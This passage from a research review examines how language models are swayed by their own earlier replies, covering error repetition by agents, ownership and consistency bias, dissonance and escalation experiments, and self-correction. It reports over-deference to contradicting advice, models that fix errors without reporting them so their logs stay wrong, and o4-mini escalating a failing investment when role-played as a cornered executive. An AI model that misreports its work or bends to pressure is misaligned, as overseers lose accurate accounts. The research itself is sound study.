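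To test whether any long history would do the same damage, Huang and colleagues took the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories and replaced all of the model's earlier messages with unrelated text of the same length. They used Wikipedia passages for most cases and random code for the coding ones. When GPT-5.2 answered again, the judge found no pollution in any of the 96 cases. This supports the view that content matters more than length, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model is unlikely to repeat an invented import path that is no longer in its context, and the experiment had no unedited replay to show how many of the 96 errors would have disappeared anyway.

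### When the evidence stays in view

A model's earlier replies can lower its accuracy even when it still has the evidence to check them against. *The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale and colleagues, 2026) tested models on videos whose frames stayed in the context throughout. A user might ask which object in the video they are thinking of, then add clues one at a time, such as that it collides with something blue. Deleting the model's earlier replies before the final answer improved accuracy in all six models tested this way, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points.

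Planting a wrong answer in a model's earlier replies lowered accuracy for all six models. Accuracy fell 28.9 points for Qwen3-VL-8B but only 2.2 for GPT-4.1, so models differ greatly in how much they follow answers they appear to have given.

Suresh and colleagues also measured how much the final answer depended on the video. They greyed out the frames that showed the relevant event, and in a separate test greyed out the same number of other frames. When the models received the whole question at once, losing the relevant frames lowered their scores by 15.0 points more than losing the others. In sharded conversations the difference was only 5.7 points, and deleting the models' earlier replies brought it back up to 13.7. The models gave less weight to the video when their own replies were in the context. That isn't always a mistake, because an earlier reply may accurately describe what the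 video showed.

Replacing each earlier reply with their neutral placeholder, "Noted.", improved four of the six models, but Kimi-VL-A3B fell from 20.8% to 7.9%. It gave "Noted." as its final answer on 2,126 of the 3,218 questions. Models can copy a placeholder, and this might account for part of the harm that "Acknowledged" did in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

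*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that a record of a failed command and its error message makes small models more likely to repeat the mistake, although it should help them avoid it. The six models tested had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the models behind commercial agents.

The main test used a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. Gumaan wrote calls that contained a known mistake, such as a misspelled tool name, and measured how likely each model was to write the same call before and after it appeared in the context as the model's own failed attempt. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's average probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and in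 none before it. The rate after the failure ranged from 43% in the smallest model to zero in two of the others.

To separate the effect of seeing the call from the effect of reading the error message, Gumaan added a condition in which the harness replied with a neutral acknowledgement. Let *a* be the failed call, *C* the context before it, *e* the error message and *n* the neutral reply. The two effects are then:

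copying = log *p*(*a* | *C*, *a*, *n*) − log *p*(*a* | *C*)

error message = log *p*(*a* | *C*, *a*, *e*) − log *p*(*a* | *C*, *a*, *n*)

The effects of copying and of the error message add up to the total change in the log-probability of writing the call again. The error message makes a repeat less likely overall only if its own effect is negative and larger in size than the effect of copying. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest of the six models, copying added 11.7 to the log-probability. The error message added another 2.2, making a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it mentioned the tool and the argument again. Overall, copying accounted for 83% of the increase.

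In a second test, the models had to repair short Python programs, and here the error messages made them less likely to repeat the faulty program. For SmolLM2-360M, having the faulty program in the context raised the log-probability of writing it again by 71.0, while the error message lowered it by 0.7, about a hundredth as much.

Repetition can outweigh the error message so heavily because it acts on every token. Once a model has begun to repeat a call, the context contains an exact example of each token that comes next. In Gumaan's tests, this multiplied the odds of each token by about 2.8 on average, and the effect compounds over the length of the call. An error message usually describes the mistake without supplying another complete call to copy. The correct call also became more likely, since it shares most of its text with the failed one, but its log-probability rose by only 4.3 on average,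 compared with 17.4 for the failed call.

Gumaan also let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks by itself. In one, it correctly converted 88 kilometres to miles, then tried to save the result with a call that the tool couldn't read. It sent the identical call four more times, until it ran out of steps. Across all the tasks, 31% of its failed calls were exact repeats of earlier ones.

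Deleting each failed call from the context raised the rate of exact repeats to 80%. The model always chose the most probable token, so restoring the context that preceded a mistake led it to make the same mistake again. Blanking helped in many of the sharded conversations because the user's later messages remained and gave the model new information. When Gumaan replaced the failed call with a short description of the error, exact repeats fell to 16%, though with so few tasks that drop could be chance. The description didn't help the model complete more tasks.

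*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found signs that a larger model, Qwen3-8B, treats its earlier replies as examples to imitate. As it wrote each token of a new reply, it gave extra attention to tokens at about the same position in its earlier replies. Periodically clearing older history raised the model's average score on eight agent tasks from 54.4 to 68.9. This also removed old observations from the environment, so removing the model's own words may not account for all of the improvement.

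### Imitation or commitment

The evidence for imitation is strong. Kimi-VL-A3B had no position to defend when it answered "Noted.", and Gumaan's models hadn't chosen the calls they repeated. Most of the increase in repetition also appeared when the harness replied neutrally, so that part didn't depend on anyone challenging the call.

But an assistant can keep an interpretation without repeating the same string. If it believes a memo is for the board, it can express that belief in new words every time, and a count of repeated calls would miss it. Copying may also be weaker in the models that run today's agents, since Sinha and colleagues found that models that reason at length did not perform worse when their own history contained errors.

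None of these experiments rules out consistency pressure. Blanking a reply removes both its words and the model's apparent commitment to them, so either change could explain an improvement. The planted answers and failed calls have the same limitation, because they were all presented as the model's own.

One reply in the filler test hints that labelling a text as the model's own isn't enough to make the model defend it. GPT-5.2 found unrelated passages in its own turns, accepted that it had written them, and immediately apologised for the "unrelated garbage text". A plausible mistake might be harder to give up than obvious nonsense. To test whether ownership matters, an experimenter has to leave the wrong answer in the context word for word and attribute it to someone else.

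## Do models defend an answer because it is theirs?

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, made this comparison in a larger experiment on how models change their minds. They asked a model a question, gave it some advice and asked it again. They varied whether the model could still see its first answer, and in one version they told the model that this answer came from another model. Most of their results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google.

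### Answering the same question twice

One question asks whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. Suppose the model picks 25.3. In the second turn, the researchers show it advice attributed to another language model and say how often that adviser is right, from 50% of the time (no better than guessing) to 100%. The researchers invented the adviser, so they can make its answer agree or disagree with the model's first answer, or they can blank out the advice. The model then gives its final answer.

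The researchers leave the model's first answer in the conversation in half of the conditions and overwrite it with "xx" in the other half. A person would still remember their first answer after it was overwritten, but the model has to answer as if for the first time. The researchers still know the first answer, so they can check whether the second one matches it.

Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. The difference was larger when the adviser disagreed, and two of the three other models that could follow advice showed a similar pattern. These are the shares of trials in which each model switched after the adviser disagreed.

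| Model | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |

GPT-4o looks different only because it gave in so easily when contradicted. When the adviser's answer was blank, GPT-4o changed its own answer 35.2% of the time if that answer was hidden and 0.7% of the time if it was visible, so it did stick to its visible answers when nothing contradicted them. o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was also swayed by its own earlier answers, unlike the later reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested.

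Sticking to an answer is sometimes reasonable. When the adviser's answer is blank, the model has no new information and so no reason to switch. In that case, Gemma never switched when it could see its first answer, but switched about 12% of the time, judging from the averages, when it couldn't. Those switches came from chance in how it generates text and small changes in the prompt, so seeing its first answer only made Gemma more stable.

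The confidence results are better evidence of a bias. Kumaran and colleagues calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, rescaled to match how often it was right. They then compared its final confidence in its first answer with the confidence Bayes' rule would give, based on its initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

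| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | 0 | 21 too high |
| Agrees | 5 too high | 9 too high |
| Disagrees | 30 too low | 9 too high |

With no advice and no visible answer, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right. Showing it its own answer made it 21 points too confident, although the answer added no new information about the city. The equivalent in people is choice-supportive bias, the tendency to think better of an option because they chose it.

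### Is it the answer or the owner?

A model could keep its first answer by simply copying it from the conversation. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers is even, a question it always gets right. In some trials they replaced its correct answer with the wrong one and left that in the conversation as Gemma's own. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was clearly rereading the question and not just repeating the earlier text.

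This control rules out blind copying, but not a weaker influence from the visible answer. Gemma still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers on a task that is trivial for it. Bad advice may explain some of these, since the average includes trials in which the adviser endorsed the wrong number. A visible answer could have more influence on the latitude questions, because Gemma often has low confidence in any alternative.

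Kumaran and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that models trust what is in their context over what they learned in training. They invented cities and put 400 of the cities' latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence was in the context too. Gemma still changed its answer less often when that answer was shown (17.2% of trials) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

In the most important control, the researchers kept the first answer the same but told Gemma that it came from another language model of similar size. The bias disappeared, with Gemma changing the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. If Gemma had only been imitating its context, seeing the answer should have made Gemma less likely to change it, no matter who had written it.

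This is the most direct evidence that ownership matters, but the prompts differed in more than whose answer it was. The prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which is a reason to ignore its answer, and included no such warning about Gemma. A fairer test would state the other model's accuracy as about 76%, the same as Gemma's on these questions.

Even if ownership is the cause, Gemma may not be defending its answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model treats its earlier answer as a stand-in for the evidence behind it, much as someone who finds an old note in their own handwriting assumes they had a reason to write it. This would make sense for a model that had lost the working from a long calculation, but it makes less sense for Gemma, which answered at once and could get everything it needed by rereading the question.

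### Stubborn and easily swayed

The table of confidence errors also contains the opposite mistake. When the adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence in that answer ended up 30 points too low.

Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in its first answer and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, Gemma's confidence should become

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

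A model that starts at 80% confidence should lose about 17 points and keep its answer. But when Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence fell, on average, 2.58 times as far as it should have. A drop that large would take the model from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers.

A visible first answer has the opposite effect. After Kumaran and colleagues subtracted that effect, the disagreement in those trials counted for about twice what it should have. In the example, Gemma would lose 34 points to the advice and gain about 21 from seeing its own answer. The two errors roughly cancel, leaving it at 67%, close to the correct 63%. The same model can therefore look stubborn when nobody objects, easily swayed when it can't see its earlier answer, and almost reasonable when both influences are present. The errors don't cancel in every model. GPT-4o still ended up 25 points too low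 when it could see its answer and the adviser disagreed.

Gemma switches answers too readily. An ideal reasoner should switch only when the adviser is more likely to be right than it is, so if the adviser is right 60% of the time, it should keep any answer in which it is more than 60% confident. With its answer hidden, Gemma was as likely to switch as to stay when it was 92% confident. With a 50% adviser, whose advice is worthless, it reached that even split at 77% confidence. A test that counted every change of mind as a success would reward this over-revision.

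Kumaran and colleagues call this hypersensitivity to contradiction, because Gemma gave agreeing advice only about 1.1 times its proper weight. They think training on human ratings may have made models too deferential, but argue that deference alone would also make models give agreeing advice too much weight.

Some of that asymmetry could come from the scale, since confidence of 80% can fall by 80 points but rise by only 20. If Gemma treated an adviser who is right 70% of the time as one who is right 90% of the time, its confidence would fall 2.9 times too far after disagreement but rise only 1.7 times too far after agreement. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Calling the advice criticism is also questionable when the first answer is hidden, because Gemma can't see that anyone has disagreed with it. It may be following the only answer it is shown.

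In *Confident but Conflicted*, Lerman (2026) tested four models on 12 claims from health science and found large differences in how readily conflicting evidence persuaded them. Clearly false claims persuaded almost none of them, so a model that is easily swayed on a doubtful question may still reject an obvious falsehood.

### Newer tests of ownership

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the two-turn experiment on models released in 2026. The closest recent test is by Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, although the models they discuss by name, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2024 and 2025. They gave models a proposed answer and either attributed it to the model itself, attributed it to another assistant, or didn't say who wrote it. Some prompts asked for a rating and others for a final answer.

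The same answer scored slightly higher when the prompt attributed it to the model than when it named another assistant, by an average of 0.105 points on a seven-point scale across 40 model versions. Despite this preference, all 34 versions in the matched comparison corrected every wrong answer, whichever source the prompt named, but those questions were too easy to reveal a difference. On a set of harder public questions, 18 versions reached the right answer almost equally often whether the wrong answer was attributed to them or to another model. The difference was 0.11 percentage points, with an interval from −1.25 to 1.45.

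Models were 1.43 points worse at correcting their own wrong answers than anonymous ones. If pressure to stay consistent affects corrections in this setting, the effect is weak.

These results are hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Kumaran's control, but differences between the two experiments could matter. Satla and Nagaraj point out that strong evidence about the right answer may override a model's preference for its own, and the latitude questions often left Gemma with little evidence. The form of the attribution may also matter. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate an action more favourably when it appears in their own turn than when a user presents the same action, but that simply telling them they wrote it has little effect. Telling a model that it wrote something may therefore do little, even if telling it that somebody else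 wrote its apparent answer is enough to make it abandon that answer.

### Essays about Vladimir Putin

Psychologists commonly produce cognitive dissonance by asking people to write an essay in favour of something they oppose. They then measure whether the writers' opinions have moved towards the essay. Opinions usually move more when the writers believe they chose to write it, because they have to explain why they argued for something they don't believe and can't blame someone else for ordering it.

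Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested this with GPT-4o. They had it write 50 essays praising Vladimir Putin, 50 criticizing him and, as a control, 50 about the normal distribution. They then announced an unrelated task and asked GPT-4o to rate Putin on four seven-point questions, such as how good a leader he is overall. The prompt told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge.

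The ratings still shifted in the direction of the essays. Lehr and colleagues report the shifts as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Compared with the control, *d* was 2.16 after a positive essay and 1.80 after a negative one.

Lehr and colleagues note that these effects are much larger than those in human studies, but this doesn't mean that GPT-4o changed its opinion more than a person would. Repeated runs of one model probably differ less than people do, and a smaller spread makes *d* larger even if the ratings move by the same amount.

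Praise in the context could also lead a model to write more praise, with no dissonance involved. Lehr and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation for their first study. In their second study, with 900 runs, they therefore varied whether GPT-4o was given a choice. In half of the prompts, they ordered it to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful because they already had plenty of the other.

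| Essay | *d* when ordered | *d* when "free to choose" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about Putin | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Negative about Putin | 1.37 | 1.83 |

The shifts were larger when GPT-4o was given an apparent choice. Little of this effect seems to have come from GPT-4o writing better essays when it could choose, and so persuading itself more. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin, and accounting for those ratings barely reduced the effect of choice.

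About three-quarters of the shift occurred even when GPT-4o had no choice, though. On the study's standardized scale, the positive and negative groups ended up 1.76 apart when the model was following orders and 2.32 apart when it was supposedly free to choose. Lehr and colleagues point out that an order usually produces little change in people. They suggest that the text already in the context may explain the shift under orders, and that something like human consistency explains the rest.

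The remaining quarter may not be evidence of a motive either. An essay that someone volunteers to write is better evidence of their opinions than one they were told to write. If GPT-4o is predicting what the essay's writer would think of Putin, it should predict a higher rating after voluntary praise, just as a reader of the conversation would. Lehr and colleagues discuss a similar account, self-perception theory, in which people infer their attitudes from their own actions.

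### The dispute over dissonance

Lehr and colleagues published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, and the journal printed a criticism that August, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study three times, with GPT-4o writing the essay in some runs and the user's message supplying it in others. One version put the whole exchange into a single message with labels for the two speakers. GPT-4o's ratings moved towards the essay every time, whoever had written it.

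This shows that an essay can change a model's ratings even if the model didn't write it. Authorship could still add to the effect, because the ratings could change in both cases but change more when the model is the author. The reruns also didn't compare giving the model a choice with giving it orders, and that comparison was the main evidence for a human-like effect. Cummins and colleagues instead argue that small changes in wording often have large and odd effects on models, and that nothing in the study shows the wording about choice is special.

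Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, rejected the criticism and offered new data against it. They stressed that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient. Both sides accept that earlier text changes what GPT-4o says about Putin, but they disagree over whether it is useful to describe that change in terms of a sense of self.

The first study matters more than this dispute for an agent that has framed its task wrongly. GPT-4o was told to disregard its essay, but the essay still shaped its answers. An instruction to ignore an earlier interpretation may fail in the same way, whether or not the agent feels anything like commitment to it. However, the study asked for ratings of a politician, and a model may be easier to shift on a question of opinion than on one it can check.

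### Investing more in a failing project

Escalation of commitment is closer to what an agent does when it keeps working on a bad plan. In the classic experiment, people invested company money in one of two divisions, learned how it had performed, and then divided a second sum between the two. They gave a failing division the most money when they had chosen it themselves.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave this task to OpenAI's o4-mini. In some runs the model had chosen where the first $10 million went, and in others it took over from a predecessor. It then had $20 million to divide. This is how much it gave, on average, to the division that had received the first investment.

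| Who made the first investment | Division had done badly | Division had done well |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model moved most of the money away from a failing division, and it was slightly quicker to do so when the mistake was its own. When o4-mini advised a vice-president who wanted to put more money into a failing division, it supported the plan in none of 500 runs.

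Two other versions produced very different results. In one, two copies of the model discussed the investment over three rounds of messages. Barkett and colleagues report that the pairs escalated in 46.2% of runs when one copy was in charge and in 99.2% when they were equals. It would matter if agents reinforced one another's bad decisions, but these figures need checking. The paper also gives 46.2% and 99.2% as the two groups' average share of money for one division, yet it gives the overall average as 48.7%, which is impossible for groups of almost equal size. The study also had no runs in which the first investment had done well, so we can't tell whether the pairs were responding to failure.

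In the other version, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed the failing division for more than 20 years. The executive's stock options depended on the division, and the prompt added job insecurity, a divorce and a child's college fees. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in more than 97% of runs.

This is weak evidence that the model was attached to its own decision, because it had only read about a decision made by a character. The prompt also gave the character a financial reason to keep the division going, and the experiment didn't test the same division with a less desperate executive. o4-mini may have been following the prompt's instruction to act like someone with a great deal to lose. The result still suggests a practical risk, since developers often give agents a role and a history.

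In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including escalation of commitment. They compared each model's answers to two versions of a management decision that differed in a chosen detail, such as who was responsible for an earlier choice. They found every bias in at least some of the models, so o4-mini's good judgement may not be typical. But each prompt stands alone, so a model can only read that it made the earlier decision. The study therefore tests how models respond to a description of responsibility, not to a choice they have actually made.

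### Where the appearance of a motive could come from

Models learn from text that people wrote, and people defend their choices. A model could reproduce that behaviour without any drive to be consistent, just as it can write an angry letter without being angry. This would fit the escalation results, in which o4-mini behaved sensibly when the prompt made it an ordinary investor and like a cornered executive when the prompt described one.

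Lehr doubts that this explains the essays. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), he argues that cognitive dissonance isn't known to be embedded in language the way prejudices about groups are. A model can learn a prejudice from which words tend to appear together, but it is less obvious how it would learn to respond differently when it has a choice.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) offer a partial answer in *Mimicry Without Understanding*. They found that GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 readily copy human behaviour that they have only read about. In one experiment, the models learned that two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. The models then favoured Tenits, even though people would have chosen the larger amount whichever currency it was in.

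They also copied behaviour that the text described as a mistake. Yechiam and Tarabeih showed the models scientific papers on loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The stronger the effect a paper reported, the more loss-averse the models became. If this also happens in training, models could have learned to show dissonance from the decades of research published on it.

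That last step is a guess. These experiments put the descriptions in the prompt, where they have a more direct effect than one paper among billions of pages of training data. The prompt for the scientific papers also included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, which is close to asking the models to copy. A better test would compare models trained with and without accounts of people defending their choices.

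A model may also repeat an error because the question misleads it in the same way each time. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, drew 20 separate answers to each question and looked at the cases in which the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers clustered on one option, and for many questions every wrong answer was the same. The clustering was stronger in larger models and in those built for reasoning. Separate attempts have no earlier answer to defend or copy, so neither consistency pressure nor imitation can explain the clustering.

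Shen and Yao also asked models for an immediate answer and then for one with full reasoning. The models repeated between 26% and 62% of their initial wrong answers, depending on the model and the test. Some of this repetition is chance, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options. Even so, an agent that returns to its first interpretation may have thought the task through again and made the same mistake, rather than defended that interpretation.

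## Finding a wrong turn in one's own reasoning

In 2023, asking a language model to check its own reasoning tended to make its answers worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again, without telling them whether they had been right. On a sample of 200 school word problems, GPT-4 solved 95.5% at the first attempt, 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense.

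Earlier studies had reported that this kind of self-correction worked, but Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. If the review ends as soon as the model's answer is right, the model can't go on to change it to a wrong one. GPT-4's score rose from 95.5% to 97.5% when the review was stopped this way. When the correct answers weren't used, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones on the word problems more often than it did the reverse. Those changes were over-revision, since a request to look for problems is no more evidence of an error than the question "are you sure?"

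Taking a majority vote among independent answers also worked better than debate for the same number of responses. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated a problem and produced nine responses between them, they solved 83.0% of the word problems. Taking the most common of nine independent answers solved 88.2%. A later survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that self-correction works when the model has reliable external feedback or has had large-scale training in self-correction.

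### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models often write "wait" partway through the chain of thought that comes before their answer, then try something else without a second prompt. This is backtracking, which means leaving the current line of reasoning or action and resuming from an earlier point.

These models are also much better at finding mistakes in reasoning they are given. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) compared models on a test of finding the first wrong step in a faulty chain of reasoning. GPT-4 averaged 40% across the test's five tasks, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 averaged 84%. The 2023 result is therefore out of date as a description of what models can do.

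A model that writes "wait" hasn't necessarily corrected anything. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what reasoning models write after their first candidate answer. Most of these reflections confirmed the answer, and usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models rarely changed approach partway through their reasoning, and that accuracy was lower when they did.

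A model is more likely to change course on a problem it finds hard, so a link between backtracking and failure doesn't mean that backtracking does harm. The timing of backtracking is more informative. In one group of competition problems that *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined, the first backtrack typically came after about 2,000 words in successful attempts and 3,000 in failed ones. Models also kept backtracking late in the failed attempts. A quick change of course often corrects a mistake, but a long series of changes suggests that the model hasn't found an approach that works.

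*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model's first reasoning step was wrong, its final answer was likely to be wrong too, especially on difficult problems. A problem's difficulty could cause both errors, so researchers test whether a model can recover from a mistake by planting one in a problem that the model could otherwise solve.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests models with the same error placed either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one example, a user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, and the model replies that it is 2. In the other version, the user only asks the question, and the error is planted at the start of the model's reply. The model could continue writing and correct it, but ends its turn instead. Since the model gave the right answer in the first version, a lack of knowledge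 can't explain the difference.

Tsui calls this difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 90.6% of the time when the user made the mistake, but 46.2% of the time when the mistake is in its own output, its blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy, 1 − 46.2/90.6, or 49%.

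The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, compared with 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows two ordinary Llama models and two "R1-Distill" versions, which DeepSeek made by training Llama models on long chains of reasoning that include corrections.

| Model | Trivial questions | School word problems | Real errors from other models' math |
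|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 97.1% | 88.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.0% | 13.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% | 68.9% | 31.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 11.3% | −3.1% | −5.0% |

A negative figure means the model did slightly better when the error was in its own output. Reasoning training removes most of the blind spot, though the smaller R1-Distill model still had a large one on the trivial questions, possibly because they did not prompt it to reason.

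A model can have a small blind spot and still often fail to correct errors. On the real errors, R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached the right answer 49.1% of the time when the error came from the user and 48.9% when it was in its own output, so its blind spot is close to zero even though it fails about half the time in both cases.

### Why "Wait" helps

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own output, and adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%. In reasoning mode, it recovered from 89.4%.

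The word "Wait" contains no information about the problem, so the model must already have been able to fix these errors. Tsui's explanation is that it had rarely seen an assistant correct itself. The typical example answer in the datasets developers use to train ordinary chat models contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while the typical example in one dataset of reasoning models' output contains 170 such words. The most natural continuation after "Wait" is an objection, and writing one requires the model to look at the problem again.

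Part of the effect may come simply from "Wait" preventing the model from stopping, as it usually would after writing "The answer is 3." and seeming to have finished. "Wait" might also push models towards objecting to everything they write, even when it is correct. The test can't detect this because every item contains an error.

Models were more likely to correct an error when it was moved from their own output to the user's message, as consistency pressure predicts. But the word "Wait" also led them to correct errors, and because it gives them no argument for changing their answer, this is evidence against a strong motive to defend it. A habit would explain both results, since training teaches models to respond to what users write and to continue what they have written themselves.

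### Fixing an error without mentioning it

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test but put the error in more places. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In some conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word in a user message, a tool's output or a block labelled as memory. They counted how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

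| Model | Only in its own reasoning | Repeated by the user | Repeated in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 60% | 87% |

Each figure comes from only 30 math problems, and Chen and colleagues kept only problems on which the model failed to correct the claim unprompted. The effect is still too large to be due to chance. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so repetition doesn't explain the effect. In Qwen2.5-72B, putting the claim between plain tags with no role label raised the correction rate from 17% to 40%, and the memory label raised it to 70%. Some of the benefit therefore comes from separating the claim from the surrounding text, regardless of who it is attributed to.

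Warning Qwen that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered its correction rate from 17% to 3%. The model often recalculated the answer correctly without mentioning the wrong claim. When Chen and colleagues scored final answers instead, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Much of the apparent failure to correct errors was therefore a failure to report them. Unreported corrections are a separate problem for an agent, because a person reading its log would still find the wrong claim uncorrected.

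These results seem to conflict with those of Satla and Nagaraj, who found that ownership made almost no difference. But Satla and Nagaraj mostly varied what the prompt said about who wrote an answer, while Tsui and Chen moved the error to a different part of the conversation. In the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, placement in the conversation mattered more than stated authorship. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, identified the planted claim every time, wherever it was.

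### Solving a slightly different question

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied errors closer to a wrong task framing than an arithmetic slip, which is a mistake within the right task. The researchers wrote the start of a reasoning model's chain of thought and let the model continue. They used four kinds of unhelpful thought, which they illustrate with this problem: a polynomial *p* of degree 5 satisfies *p*(*n*) = *n*/(*n*² − 1) for *n* = 2, 3, …, 7, and the task is to find *p*(8).

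| Kind of thought | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Rambles without using the question | Decides that "this is the answer" |
| Irrelevant | Solves an unrelated question | Works out what plants make from sunlight |
| Misdirecting | Solves a slightly different question | Finds *p*(6) for a polynomial of degree 3 |
| Incorrect | Tries to solve the right question but makes mistakes | Concludes that *p*(8) = 1/9 |

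The tempting shortcut is to put 8 into the formula and get 8/63, but the formula is only guaranteed up to 7. One way to solve the problem is to define *q*(*x*) = (*x*² − 1)*p*(*x*) − *x*. This polynomial has degree 7 and equals zero at 2, 3, …, 7, so it must have the form

*q*(*x*) = (*ax* + *b*)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)…(*x* − 7).

At *x* = 1 and *x* = −1, the term containing *p* vanishes, which gives *q*(1) = −1 and *q*(−1) = 1. Solving for the two unknowns gives *a* = −29/40,320 and *b* = −27/40,320. It follows that *q*(8) = −37/8, and

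*p*(8) = (8 − 37/8)/63 = 3/56.

The planted misdirecting thought contains a solution for *p*(6), where *p* is a polynomial of degree 3 that follows the same formula for *n* = 2, 3, 4 and 5. The same method gives 1/15, matching the answer in the planted thought, so a model that rechecked its algebra would find nothing wrong. It could discover the error only by rereading the question and noticing that the problem there is a different one. Likewise, the agent that put a red block in a red bowl could discover its error only by returning to its original task.

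### Recognising a bad thought and escaping it

Yang and colleagues tested five R1-Distill models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on up to 2,064 questions in math, science and coding. They first showed each model a question with an unhelpful thought and asked whether the thought was useful. The models recognised most uninformative, irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts, and the large ones were almost perfect on irrelevant thoughts. The models did poorly on incorrect thoughts, which they could detect only by checking the solution.

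The models did much worse when the same thoughts were planted as their own reasoning. Without planted thoughts, every model averaged above 70% on the questions. All four kinds of planted thought lowered accuracy, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Irrelevant thoughts were among the most damaging, even though the large models could recognise them almost every time.

The gap is partly due to the wording of the recognition test. The researchers asked whether the thought had solved the given question or a different one, which tells the model what to look for. A model in the middle of its reasoning gets no such hint. Still, the result shows that the models could compare a thought with the question but usually didn't do so unprompted. They therefore seem more likely to have missed the mistake than to have noticed it and decided to persist.

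The failures of the 70-billion-parameter model support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which a short irrelevant thought had led the model to a wrong answer. In 28, it continued with the wrong subject. In 29, it stopped at least once to reconsider, but only to check a detail of the wrong problem, so counting how often it reconsidered would have made it look careful. In 16 of 30 successful cases, by contrast, the model reconsidered and realised that it was on the wrong question.

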